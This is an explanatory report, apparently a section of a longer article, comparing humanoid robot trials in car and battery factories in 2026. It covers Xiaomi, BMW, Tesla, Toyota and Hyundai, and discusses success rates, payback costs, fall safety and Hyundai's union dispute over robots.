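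The apartment trial gives some idea of the market Xiaomi wants to reach after its factories. In a 32-minute uncut video, a robot on wheels tidied three shared rooms and completed more than 50 small tasks, such as sweeping crumbs off a table and straightening cushions. It then checked each room for anything it had missed. Homes are less predictable than a sorting station, but mistakes such as a misplaced cushion matter less because they don't delay production.

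量子位 argues that Xiaomi has an advantage over Figure in factory work because it owns the plant. BMW can lend Figure a workstation, but is unlikely to share its production data with an outside robot maker. Xiaomi's engineers can connect their robots to the factory's systems and use everything they record there. The carts that came and went on their own are an example of this advantage.

It also removes a check on the company's claims. BMW could contradict Figure about how many robots were working at Spartanburg, but Xiaomi makes its robots, is their only factory customer and supplies nearly all the figures about them. 量子位 expects the robots to move on to Xiaomi's phone and appliance factories and eventually to those of its suppliers. A supplier that had to pay for the robots would have good reason to check their output itself.

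## Humanoids at other carmakers in 2026

Xiaomi was one of several companies that moved humanoids further into car production in 2026. BMW started a pilot in Leipzig, Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a high-volume line, and Toyota put humanoids to paid work in Canada. In China, humanoids started work on battery lines at SAIC-GM, a joint venture between SAIC and General Motors, and at CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries. Most of these companies published less than Xiaomi about how well their robots worked, but some were well ahead of it in hours worked by their robots or in robots built.

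### AEON at BMW's Leipzig plant

The Leipzig robot, AEON, comes from Hexagon Robotics in Zurich. Its parent company, Hexagon, has long supplied BMW with sensors and software. AEON is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and has wheels instead of feet, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Engineers can fit its torso with different grippers, hands or scanners.

BMW first tested AEON at the plant in December 2025 and planned a second test for April. The pilot had begun by June, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). The robots are to help assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. Battery workers have to wear cumbersome protective gear, according to BMWBLOG. The site reported before the pilot that BMW would use two robots on two jobs, and expected both jobs to be part of regular production by the end of the year. It is unclear whether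 BMW met that date.

One of the jobs is carrying spoilers from one line to another, about a hundred feet (30 metres) away. Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, described it in an interview with Koetsier (2026), *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*. At its top speed of 2.5 metres per second, AEON would cover that distance in 12 seconds, compared with about 22 for a person walking normally. It may have to move more slowly around people, but on a job like this a robot can make up some of the time it loses handling parts by travelling faster between lines.

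Hexagon considers cycle time and human intervention the most important measures, according to Koetsier. Figure chose the same two measures at Spartanburg, along with accuracy. BMW Group did not report cycle time or human intervention in its account of the Leipzig pilot.

According to BMWBLOG, AEON can change its own battery in 23 seconds. This is an advantage over Xiaomi's robots, which took turns leaving the panel station to charge. The swap could fit within one 76-second cycle if the robot had 23 seconds to spare.

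Hexagon and BMW gave very different figures for how much training a job takes. Robert said that AEON could work autonomously after about 20 teleoperated demonstrations. BMW's robotics centre recorded about 2,000 for a single job, picking parts out of a bin, and trained the model overnight. BMW's number is probably the better guide to factory work, since a robot may manage a task after 20 demonstrations and still fail too often to be useful. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 demonstrations would take about 11 hours, close to the nine hours per task that Xiaomi used to adapt its newer model in July.

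BMW's assembly lines have a takt time of 55 to 56 seconds, and workers climb into moving cars to fit parts. A BMW representative told BMWBLOG that a robot doing this was not foreseeable in the near future. If Xiaomi's nut-loading robots needed their full 76 seconds on these lines, they would be about 20 seconds late on every car, and BMW would need two stations taking alternate cars.

In September BMW was still working out which jobs suit humanoids. At its plant in Landshut, Germany, people performed tasks wearing motion-capture suits and data gloves, and engineers turned the recordings into training material for robots, according to Automotive Business' *BMW é mais uma alemã que aposta na manufatura robotizada* (2026). The work supports the pilots in Leipzig and Spartanburg.

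### Figure 03 at Spartanburg

In Spartanburg, the newer Figure 03 sorts parts into trolleys, a job much like Xiaomi's panel sorting. A tugger train or self-driving cart then takes each trolley to the assembly line, according to Carscoops' *BMW’s Newest American Worker Is A Robot That Looks Eerily Human* (2026).

The robot has touch sensors in its hands, a camera in each palm and wireless charging, none of which Torka lists as a feature of Figure 02. The palm cameras address a problem that Xiaomi's researchers described, in which the hand hides the part it is about to grip. The job was at an early stage in June, when BMW and Figure were developing it both at the plant and at Figure's own site. BMW's only public comment on the robots' performance is that they are still slower than people.

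BMWBLOG also reports that the 2025 deployment used two Figure 02 robots, with one loading parts while the other charged. This would explain why the second robot stood idle in Brett Adcock's video, and it fits BMW's statement that only one worked at a time.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has built far more humanoids than it has found work for. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, a number the company is unlikely to have reached, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. At the start of 2026 Tesla promised a production line before the end of the year, and by October it had begun early production in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that used to make the Model S and Model X.

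Tesla's output of Optimus robots rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to figures from the news site The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla built 300 a week from the beginning of August, it passed 5,000 in late November, about a year later than Musk had predicted. Tesla eventually aims to build about 20,000 a week on the line.

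Most of these robots are for testing, training and collecting data. The ones that work in Tesla's factories stay in tightly controlled, supervised areas, and engineers program them for specific tasks. They are not the version Tesla intends to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests.

On Tesla's October earnings call, Musk estimated that the first deliveries of Optimus to outside customers would begin around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability all still needed work. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, also reported that customer shipments could begin in 2027. In early December, Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale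 Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

The hand is the main hardware problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear. Musk pointed out that a robot's skin can't heal and said that Optimus must not wear out after a month of use. A month is a short life for a factory machine, but it is still hard to achieve with a robot hand. A hand that gripped something every ten seconds around the clock would reach the 150,000 grips of Xiaomi's test in 17 days.

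Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would produce 100,000 hours of recordings daily, as much as Xiaomi has collected in total with hand-held grippers. But much of it would show robots failing or repeating themselves, so an hour of practice may be less useful than an hour of skilled human work.

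Musk criticised other companies' demonstrations as scripted routines that wouldn't hold up in the real world. The Information reported that Tesla's own factory robots also do only the tasks their engineers set them. In October, Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Tesla has not published a success rate for any factory job, and a video would not provide one.

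### Hyundai and Toyota

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid Atlas. Carscoops reported in August that Hyundai intends to use its robots to organise parts for assembly workers. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Hyundai announced that Atlas would start sorting parts at its electric car plant in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. Hyundai's programme is therefore the least advanced of these in car production, although Lambert considers the Atlas robot itself at least as advanced as Optimus.

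Toyota's Canadian plant has a more modest robot in regular use. After a year-long evaluation, the company signed a commercial agreement in February 2026 for Digit, a two-legged humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics. Digit unloads totes of parts from an automated tugger, so it handles boxes of a standard shape and doesn't have to grip the parts themselves.

Toyota's decision to pay for the robots is useful evidence because the company first had a year to see how often they failed and how much help they needed. The success rate cannot be inferred from the purchase, however, and UBTECH's Michael Tam has admitted that some manufacturers buy humanoids for fear of falling behind. Toyota's long evaluation makes that motive less likely.

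### The battery lines at SAIC-GM and CATL

The fastest robot in any of these programmes works on the battery line for the Buick E7 and takes about two seconds per unit. AgiBot (Zhiyuan in Chinese) developed it with SAIC-GM and calls it "Nengzai No. 1". It has been on the line since March 2026, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). The robot positions itself to within 0.1 millimetres and processes camera and depth data for several battery cells in one second.

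At two seconds per unit, the robot would handle 38 units in the 76 seconds Xiaomi's robots take for one attempt, so it would need a much higher success rate to run for as long without a failure. Xiaomi's robots succeed in 98% of attempts and so fail about once every 63 minutes. The faster robot would handle 1,900 units in that time, so it would have to succeed in about 99.95% of attempts. AgiBot reported a rate of more than 99.9% for its G2 robot on another production line, but Gasgoo gives no rate for the Buick line.

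The 0.1 millimetre figure is the robot's positioning precision, and conventional industrial arms have been similarly precise for decades. Two seconds per unit is also an ordinary pace for a conventional arm picking identical parts from a regular arrangement. If the cells arrive in such an arrangement, the job is probably easier for a robot than the 0.1 millimetre figure suggests.

CATL is a supplier rather than a carmaker, but its plants do similar work. The Galbot S1, made by the Beijing company Galaxy General, moves and picks materials on CATL's production lines. In March it passed acceptance testing, the customer's check that a machine meets agreed requirements, at a plant in Ningde. Gasgoo reported in July that the robot had since replaced people in these jobs.

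An acceptance test is more convincing than a video, because a customer that accepts a bad machine has to use it. But Gasgoo doesn't specify the speed or error rate that CATL demanded, so it's unclear how demanding the test was. Cang Yu, who runs Galaxy General's industrial business, said flexible robots appeal to battery makers because packs with the same specification can carry their labels in different places for different carmakers, and rebuilding a conventional line for each change takes a long time.

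### The programmes side by side

The table lists these programmes with Xiaomi's results and the earlier pilots, roughly in date order. A blank cell means no cited account includes a figure.

| Programme | Task | Robots | Running time | Pace | Success rate | Human help | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr, Walker S Lite, 2024 | Packing and moving loads | | 21 days | | | | Pilot |
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 02, 2025 | Loading sheet metal | 2, one at a time | 1,250 hours | 84 seconds required | | | Pilot on a live line |
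| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo, 2025 | Learning to handle parts | Fewer than 10 | | | | Teleoperation for training | Data collection |
| UBTECH's customers, Walker S2, 2025 | Stacking boxes, quality checks | 500 delivered | | 30–50% of a worker's output | | A person changes the hands | Sales, many for pilots |
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Loading nuts | 2 | 3 hours | 76 seconds | 90.2% | | Trial |
| SAIC-GM, Nengzai No. 1, from March 2026 | Handling battery cells | | | About 2 seconds per unit | | | In production |
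| CATL, Galbot S1, from March 2026 | Moving and picking materials | | | | | | In production |
| Toyota Canada, Digit, 2026 | Unloading totes | | | | | | Paid work |
| BMW Leipzig, AEON, 2026 | Battery and component work | 2 planned | | | | | Pilot |
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03, 2026 | Sorting parts into trolleys | | | Slower than people | | | Pilot |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Loading nuts | | | | 98% | | Trial |
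| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Sorting panels, folding boxes | | 15-minute video of panel sorting | | 90% each | Remote takeover possible | Trial |
| Tesla, Optimus, autumn 2026 | Specific tasks in Tesla's plants | Several hundred built a week | | | | Supervised areas | Mostly testing |
| Xiaomi, November 2026 | Sorting panels | 2 | 8 hours | "Full day's need" | | None from the attendant | Trial |
| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2, November 2026 | Sorting brackets | | | | 96% | | Proof of concept |
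| Hyundai, Atlas, from 2028 | Sorting parts | | | | | | Planned |

Only four of the 16 rows have a success rate, and three of those are Xiaomi's. None of the four includes the number of attempts.

BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Xiaomi and Hyundai have all chosen sorting or sequencing parts as a job for humanoids. A slow attempt at these jobs rarely delays a car, so a good result in sorting is weak evidence that the same robot could work at a station with a fixed takt time.

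### Why the figures can't be ranked

Xiaomi's 98% for nuts and 90% for panels can't be ranked directly against Apollo 2's 96%, because the percentages have different units. Xiaomi's 98% is for pairs of nuts, while Apollo 2's 96% might be for single brackets or whole containers. If it is for single brackets, it is fairer to compare it with the rate for one side of Xiaomi's workpiece, which was about 99% if the two sides failed independently.

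Differences in speed can also reverse a ranking by success rate. A hypothetical robot that sorted one bracket every ten seconds and got 96% right would make a mistake about every four minutes, whereas Xiaomi's robots in March, with a 90.2% success rate, failed about every 13 minutes. The slower robots would need attention less often, but the faster one would get far more done between mistakes. A useful ranking would need the pace and success rate from the same run, and only Xiaomi's March trial has both.

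The time limits differ too. Xiaomi's 76-second limit is set by the production line and covers a complete job, including any adjustments the robots need. Figure's 84 seconds cover walking and handling three parts, while SAIC-GM's two seconds are for a single unit. The robot described as "slower than humans" may have no fixed time limit.

Unlike Xiaomi's robots, AEON doesn't have to balance on two feet, so it can put more of its computing and battery power into its task. Robert said that Hexagon had tested several ways of moving and found wheels by far the most efficient on smooth factory floors. General Motors is trying robots that have arms and hands but don't walk around. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops.

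Robot counts are also hard to compare. UBTECH's 500 are robots delivered, Tesla's several hundred a week are robots produced, and BMW's two in Leipzig are robots assigned to particular jobs. Some published totals may not refer to humanoids. According to Gasgoo, UQI, a logistics company that UBTECH co-founded, has put nearly 10,000 robots into car plants. That is about 20 times the number of humanoids UBTECH delivered in 2025, so most of them are presumably self-driving carts.

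### Is seating a nut harder than loading or carrying?

A simple model shows how much a tight tolerance matters. Suppose a robot's errors to the left or right and forwards or backwards are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size of σ. The chance that it places a part within a distance r of the target is

P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

With σ at 1.5 millimetres, the robot would meet Figure 02's tolerance of 5 millimetres 99.6% of the time. It would place three parts in a row correctly almost 99% of the time, close to Figure's target. If a nut had to be within 2 millimetres of the pin, the same robot would succeed only 59% of the time, and at 1 millimetre only 20%. Xiaomi has not published the tolerance of its pin, and the robot must also line up the splines inside the nut, which the model does not cover.

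By this measure, seating a nut is much harder than placing sheet metal. Setting a tote on a shelf is the easiest of the three, because an error of a centimetre rarely matters.

But a robot that misses the pin can try again. If each try had an independent 59% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within three tries would be 93%, close to the 95% per side that Xiaomi's March figure implies. The tight tolerance would then reduce speed as well as accuracy, which matters because Xiaomi's robots had a limit of 76 seconds.

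Figure 02's job was less precise than Xiaomi's but harder in other ways. It handled large parts, which magnify small errors in angle. If a robot holds a half-metre sheet by one end and tilts it by one degree, the other end moves by almost 9 millimetres, well outside Figure's tolerance. The same tilt moves the edge of a 20-millimetre nut by about a third of a millimetre. Figure 02 also had to walk to the fixture, so it stood in a slightly different place each time, and it had only about two seconds to place each part.

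Carrying is easiest when the load is a standard box. Picking loose or flexible parts is a different task, and Xiaomi's results are the best evidence on it because the same company reported them all and probably counted them in a similar way. In July its robots scored 98% with nuts and 90% with both panels and boxes. The robots had started on nuts several months earlier, so the March result for nuts, 90.2%, is the fairer comparison, and it is almost the same as the July result for panels.

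Xiaomi's figures are therefore not evidence that seating a nut is harder than sorting soft panels. The nut job looks harder than carrying totes and seems to need more precision than loading sheet metal. It also has a strict pace, unlike sorting jobs, in which a robot can work ahead.

### Where Xiaomi leads and where it trails

Xiaomi's March trial is the only one in the table with a running time, a pace and a measured success rate. Xiaomi returned to the same station four months later and reported the same measure, which none of the others did.

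Figure 02 worked more than a hundred times as long as Xiaomi's two timed runs, which total 11 hours. Xiaomi's robots must have worked many more hours than that, since the company tested them at the factory for months, but it has not published a total. The Galbot S1 may have passed Figure 02 by now. If it has worked one eight-hour shift every weekday since the middle of March, it has reached about 1,500 hours, but that schedule is a guess.

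Toyota and CATL are ahead of Xiaomi in another way, because their robots have moved from testing to regular work for a customer that had to approve them. Xiaomi still described its robots as interns in July, and it called the November shift a preliminary validation. Tesla and UBTECH have built far more robots. Xiaomi has reported using at most two at a station and has not given a total for the factory.

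## The argument over cost, safety and jobs

By the summer of 2026, Toyota and CATL had humanoids in regular use. But the Chinese carmaker XPeng was prioritising showrooms for its own robot, and Hyundai's workers in South Korea were on strike, partly over robots. Engineers, investors and unions disagreed about whether car plants needed human-shaped robots, and much of the argument in favour came from people selling the machines.

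### Hard-to-fill jobs and changing models

Wan Xin is head of strategy and product at UQI, the logistics company that UBTECH co-founded. At a conference that Gasgoo reported on in July 2026, Wan said the car industry was short of workers mainly in assembly, picking and inspection. Plants struggle to recruit for these jobs, which involve repetition, bending and long periods of standing, and labour costs keep rising. Wan argued that robot arms and self-driving carts can't fill the gap because the work is too irregular.

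Fixed equipment also has to change with the product. Cang Yu of Galaxy General said the next model often arrives before a plant has earned back the cost of rebuilding a line. Cang added that Chinese companies with plants in Europe and Mexico have even more trouble with staffing. The evidence Cang offered was mostly anecdotal, such as that workers at a Mexican factory might not show up the day after a World Cup win.

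Wan and Cang both work for companies that sell robots. Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the state-owned carmaker FAW, would be a buyer and largely agrees with them. Lu's support carries more weight because a carmaker gains little by overselling another company's machines. According to Lu, conventional robots follow preset paths that suit one job and perceive little of their surroundings. Near people, they must be enclosed or run so slowly that output falls.

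The argument for a human shape is that engineers designed most manual stations for people, so a machine with the same reach and hands could work at them without a new fixture or feeder. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, quotes Figure's chief executive presenting the choice as one between millions of specialised robots and a single humanoid that can do millions of tasks. Brooks thinks this is fantasy.

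Xiaomi's trials only partly support the idea that a robot can simply take a worker's place. The robots used boxes, racks and a nut feeder much as a person would, but Xiaomi had to connect them to the factory's computer system and give them somewhere to charge.

### The forecast of 750,000 robots

Wan also expected humanoids to replace 15% of workers in Chinese car manufacturing within three to five years. The industry employs more than 5 million people, so this would take 750,000 robots.

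The calculation assumes that one robot replaces one worker. UBTECH says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a worker. At that rate, replacing 750,000 people would take 1.5 to 2.5 million robots working the same hours. If robots matched a worker's speed and covered two shifts a day, 375,000 would be enough. The 15% is also an assumption, and using 5% instead would give a third as many robots.

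Building 750,000 robots for Chinese car plants in five years would require an average of 150,000 a year. Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China for all purposes in 2026, according to Chan (2026), in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*. Output could grow fast enough, since the research company Omdia forecasts annual shipments of more than a million advanced robots by the early 2030s, though that is towards the end of Wan's five-year period or after it.

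Current demand is also a weak guide to what carmakers will want. Chinese customers ordered more than 2 billion yuan's worth of humanoids in 2025, but many of the orders came from state-owned companies that wanted them for power plants, data centres or entertainment.

### Would a simpler machine do?

Chan points out that many factories already have robot arms for repetitive single jobs and may need few humanoids. Xiaomi's nut station supports this objection, because the robots there never had to walk.

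Brooks predicts that within fifteen years, today's two-legged designs will be gone and "humanoid" will refer to robots with wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups. Factories already rely on simple hands. Schunk, a German supplier, sells more than 1,000 varieties of two-fingered gripper, while Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so Brooks has a commercial interest in this prediction too.

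Lei Jun's reply, that a humanoid can move to another job without new hardware, is a good argument for general-purpose hands and software but a weaker one for legs. Lu Peng mostly complains about how conventional robots perceive and plan, and a humanoid's neural networks can also control an arm on a wheeled base. Xiaomi tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on two arms at a workbench. Legs would help on stairs or uneven ground, but none of the factory jobs Xiaomi has described involves either.

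### Can a robot learn to use its hands by watching?

Brooks's main argument is about how companies train robot hands. Neural networks have learned from huge amounts of data to transcribe speech, label images and write fluent text, and humanoid companies hope to repeat this success with recordings of people at work.

Brooks argues that in each of those successes, engineers first put the raw data into a form that suited learning. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that partly go back to the telephone. Image networks detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design based on the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into fragments of words. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, or a technology to record, store and replay it.

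Brooks uses an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much this matters. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hand and feel the rest of it. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, roughly ten times the number of measuring points in one of Xiaomi's robot fingertips.

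When Brooks wrote the essay in September 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to train robots on video of people's hands. Brooks concluded that such video leaves out the most important data, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the criticism in Fortune the following February as a warning to investors.

One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands. Another reader thought that other sensors could replace touch. Brooks did not dispute this, but said he was criticising training with ordinary cameras alone. The most serious objection came from a reader who drew a comparison with language. Sceptics had long maintained that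 a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to, and they were wrong. The reader conceded that the internet holds no comparable supply of data on dexterity.

Xiaomi's results support parts of both positions. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned mainly from camera recordings without touch and needed only a few hours of extra data to succeed at new tasks most of the time, which supports learning by watching. But Xiaomi added touch sensors and practice on the job for loading nuts, much as Brooks would have advised. The 98% success rate shows that a robot can learn one precise job, but Brooks would not call that dexterity unless the skill carried over to other jobs.

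### Why XPeng chose showrooms

When XPeng introduced its humanoid, Iron, in November 2024, it said the robot was already helping to assemble the P7+ saloon, according to McKay's *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*. A year later, XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, said driving screws in factories was not the best use for a humanoid. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) reported that such work wore the robots out quickly in XPeng's tests, and that a single hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years.

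XPeng therefore chose guided tours and help for shoppers as Iron's first jobs, though it also named the steelmaker Baosteel as a partner for industrial trials, according to CGTN (2025). He Xiaopeng's account is unusually useful because he had a robot to promote and a car factory where he could use it.

It does not transfer directly to Xiaomi's nut station, because placing a nut should wear a hand much less than driving a screw.

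XPeng has since softened its position without reversing it. In September 2026 it opened a robot production line and planned to use Iron in its stores and, at its industrial parks, for inspections and handling small items, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). In November it scheduled production for January 2027, after which the robots are to work as trainee sales assistants in its Chinese showrooms. He expects wider use in homes around 2029 or later, TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) reported.

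Iron now has 21 degrees of freedom in each hand, but He Xiaopeng said that its hand skills were still at an early stage and that it was best at stable, repetitive tasks, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Factories offer such tasks, so XPeng's remaining objection to factory work is probably the cost and durability of the hands.

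### A payback calculation

The payback period is the time a machine needs to save as much money as it cost. For a robot that takes over a worker's job, a simple version is

payback = price of the robot / (wages saved − new hands − attendants)

where everything below the line is a yearly amount. Xiaomi has not published what its robot costs, so this example uses other makers' prices and some assumptions:

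- **Robot:** 310,000 yuan. Morgan Stanley estimated the average price in 2025 at $46,000, according to Chan.
- **Worker:** 100,000 yuan a year for one shift, including insurance. This is an assumed round figure.
- **Hours:** two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, at one job every 76 seconds. With one grip per job, that is 189,500 grips a year.
- **Hand:** 150,000 grips, the number in Xiaomi's test. The price of 50,000 yuan for a replacement is an assumption.

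A robot as fast as a person would replace one worker on each shift and save 200,000 yuan a year in wages. It would use up 1.26 hands a year, at a cost of 63,000 yuan. If nobody had to watch it, it would save a net 137,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in 2.3 years.

The table adds attendants and slower robots. Having an attendant on both shifts costs 200,000 yuan a year, divided among the robots the attendant looks after. The rows for three robots match the earlier estimate for a 90.2% success rate, and the rows for 16 match the estimate for 98%, both with one robot per station. The rows for two robots match Xiaomi's November shift.

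| Speed compared with a worker | Robots per attendant | Yearly saving (yuan) | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | No attendant | 137,000 | 2.3 years |
| Same | 16 | 124,000 | 2.5 years |
| Same | 3 | 70,000 | 4.4 years |
| Same | 2 | 37,000 | 8.4 years |
| Half | No attendant | 68,000 | 4.5 years |
| Half | 16 | 56,000 | 5.5 years |
| Half | 2 | −32,000 | Never |

The half-speed rows apply only away from the line, in jobs such as sorting.

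Supervision affects the payback period more than the robot's price does. At full speed, going from two robots per attendant to 16 shortens the payback from 8.4 years to 2.5, while halving the robot's price would shorten it only to 4.2. The rise from 90.2% to 98% at the nut station could therefore be worth a great deal to Xiaomi if it means the robots need less help.

The saving depends just as much on how long the hands last and what they cost. If the robot needed three grips per job instead of one, it would wear out almost four hands a year, and the yearly saving would fall to about 10,000 yuan even without an attendant. If a hand cost three years of a worker's pay, in line with He Xiaopeng's remark, replacing hands would cost more each year than the robot saved in wages. However, a hand that passed the test may last well beyond it, which would lower the replacement cost.

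Robot prices vary widely. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai company, charges about $99,000 (670,000 yuan) for a humanoid with finely controlled hands. Working at full speed, with 16 robots per attendant, it would pay for itself in 5.4 years. AgiBot's co-founder has promised a cost of less than 200,000 yuan once production is large enough, according to China Daily (2025). A price of 200,000 yuan would shorten the payback to 1.6 years.

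Cang Yu's point about overseas plants also seems stronger on these figures. Where a worker costs 400,000 yuan a year, the average robot working at full speed, with one attendant for every 16 robots, would pay for itself in less than six months. The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, downtime and the engineers who set up each station, so real payback periods would be longer.

### A machine that falls when its power is cut

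An emergency stop can make a two-legged robot collapse, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

Xiaomi's new robot weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the energy released is

E = mgh = 66 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

A 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from just over five metres would hit the floor with the same energy.

A fall with the motors still running may be worse. Brooks explains that a humanoid recovers from a stumble by putting a lot of energy into its legs. If it fails to recover, its stiff metal legs can swing out fast enough to injure someone badly. Small humanoids are a poor guide to this danger. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking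 robot.

Engineers could make the robot sit or kneel before the power goes off, but this takes time and depends on the motors and software that may have caused the emergency. XPeng's Iron robot has a system for recovering its balance and a remote control with an emergency stop. Gasgoo describes these features but not what the robot does when someone presses the button.

Someone who appears to work for Agility, the maker of Digit, replied in the comments under Brooks's essay that plants can keep humanoids in a separate work area, as they do with other robots, and that the company expected to have a robot that could safely leave that area within 24 months. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, advised readers not to expect one soon. Separation is a sound safety measure, but it weakens the economic case because a station built for a person may have no room for a fence.

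Safety standards lag behind the development of humanoid robots. In 2025, the international standards body ISO was still developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Its current status is unclear. A separate international standard for walking robots, which the Russian site iXBT reported in September 2026, tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, but a robot could do well on these tests and still be dangerous to people standing beside it.

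China's industry ministry wants at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, covering safety, ethics, testing and factory work, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry published a draft plan in August and took comments until 23 September. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, while fewer dealt with standards.

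### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robot

Like Lu Weibing, Hyundai's union in South Korea expected humanoids to replace people in some jobs, and it acted before any robot had arrived.

In January 2026, soon after Hyundai announced that its Atlas robot would start work in Georgia in 2028, the company's Korean union warned of "employment shocks". It told members that no such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Leggett (2026) noted that Hyundai had presented Atlas as a way to take on riskier work and reduce physical strain. Atlas could do this and still replace workers, so the two positions are compatible.

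By June the union was preparing to use a strike to win job protections, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). Partial strikes began in mid-July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The union also wanted bigger bonuses and a higher retirement age, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), so robots were only one of several causes. Some coverage, including the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), presented the dispute as a strike against a robot.

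Hyundai replied that it needed robotics to stay competitive. In the agreement of 25 August, it promised to share information about new projects with the union and to work with it in responding to changes in the industry, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). They also agreed to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses, and Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028.

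Members approved the deal on 31 August by 19,183 votes to 11,914, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026). The site is hostile to the union's leaders, but its criticism of the hiring promise is worth taking seriously. The site reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade, about 20 times the number it now plans to add.

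In January, the union had demanded a veto over robots. The reported terms instead give it information and talks, and do not require its consent before Atlas enters a Korean plant. The dispute also hurt Hyundai, which lost production of around 55,200 vehicles, according to industry sources cited by The Korea Times.

In July the two sides were also reviewing a different protection, a fixed monthly salary for production workers that would keep pay steady as factories automate, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*. Otherwise, workers who depend on overtime and night-shift allowances could keep their jobs but lose income to robots.

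### Have humanoids replaced anyone?

The clearest claim of robots replacing workers concerns the Galbot S1 at CATL. It comes from the robot's maker, Galaxy General, and Gasgoo's report does not cover how many posts disappeared or whether the workers moved to other jobs.

Fulin, a Chinese car parts maker, ordered almost 100 of AgiBot's A2-W robots in 2025 after the robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift in a livestreamed test. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) called the robots full-time workers, but neither the order nor the box count is evidence that people lost jobs.

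Xiaomi has not reported that its robots replaced anyone, and they may not have saved any labour on its November shift. One attendant stood by for two robots. If each robot was half as productive as a person, the pair did one person's work and took up one person's time. If the robots worked as fast as people and each attendant covered 16 of them, one attendant would replace 16 workers on each shift.
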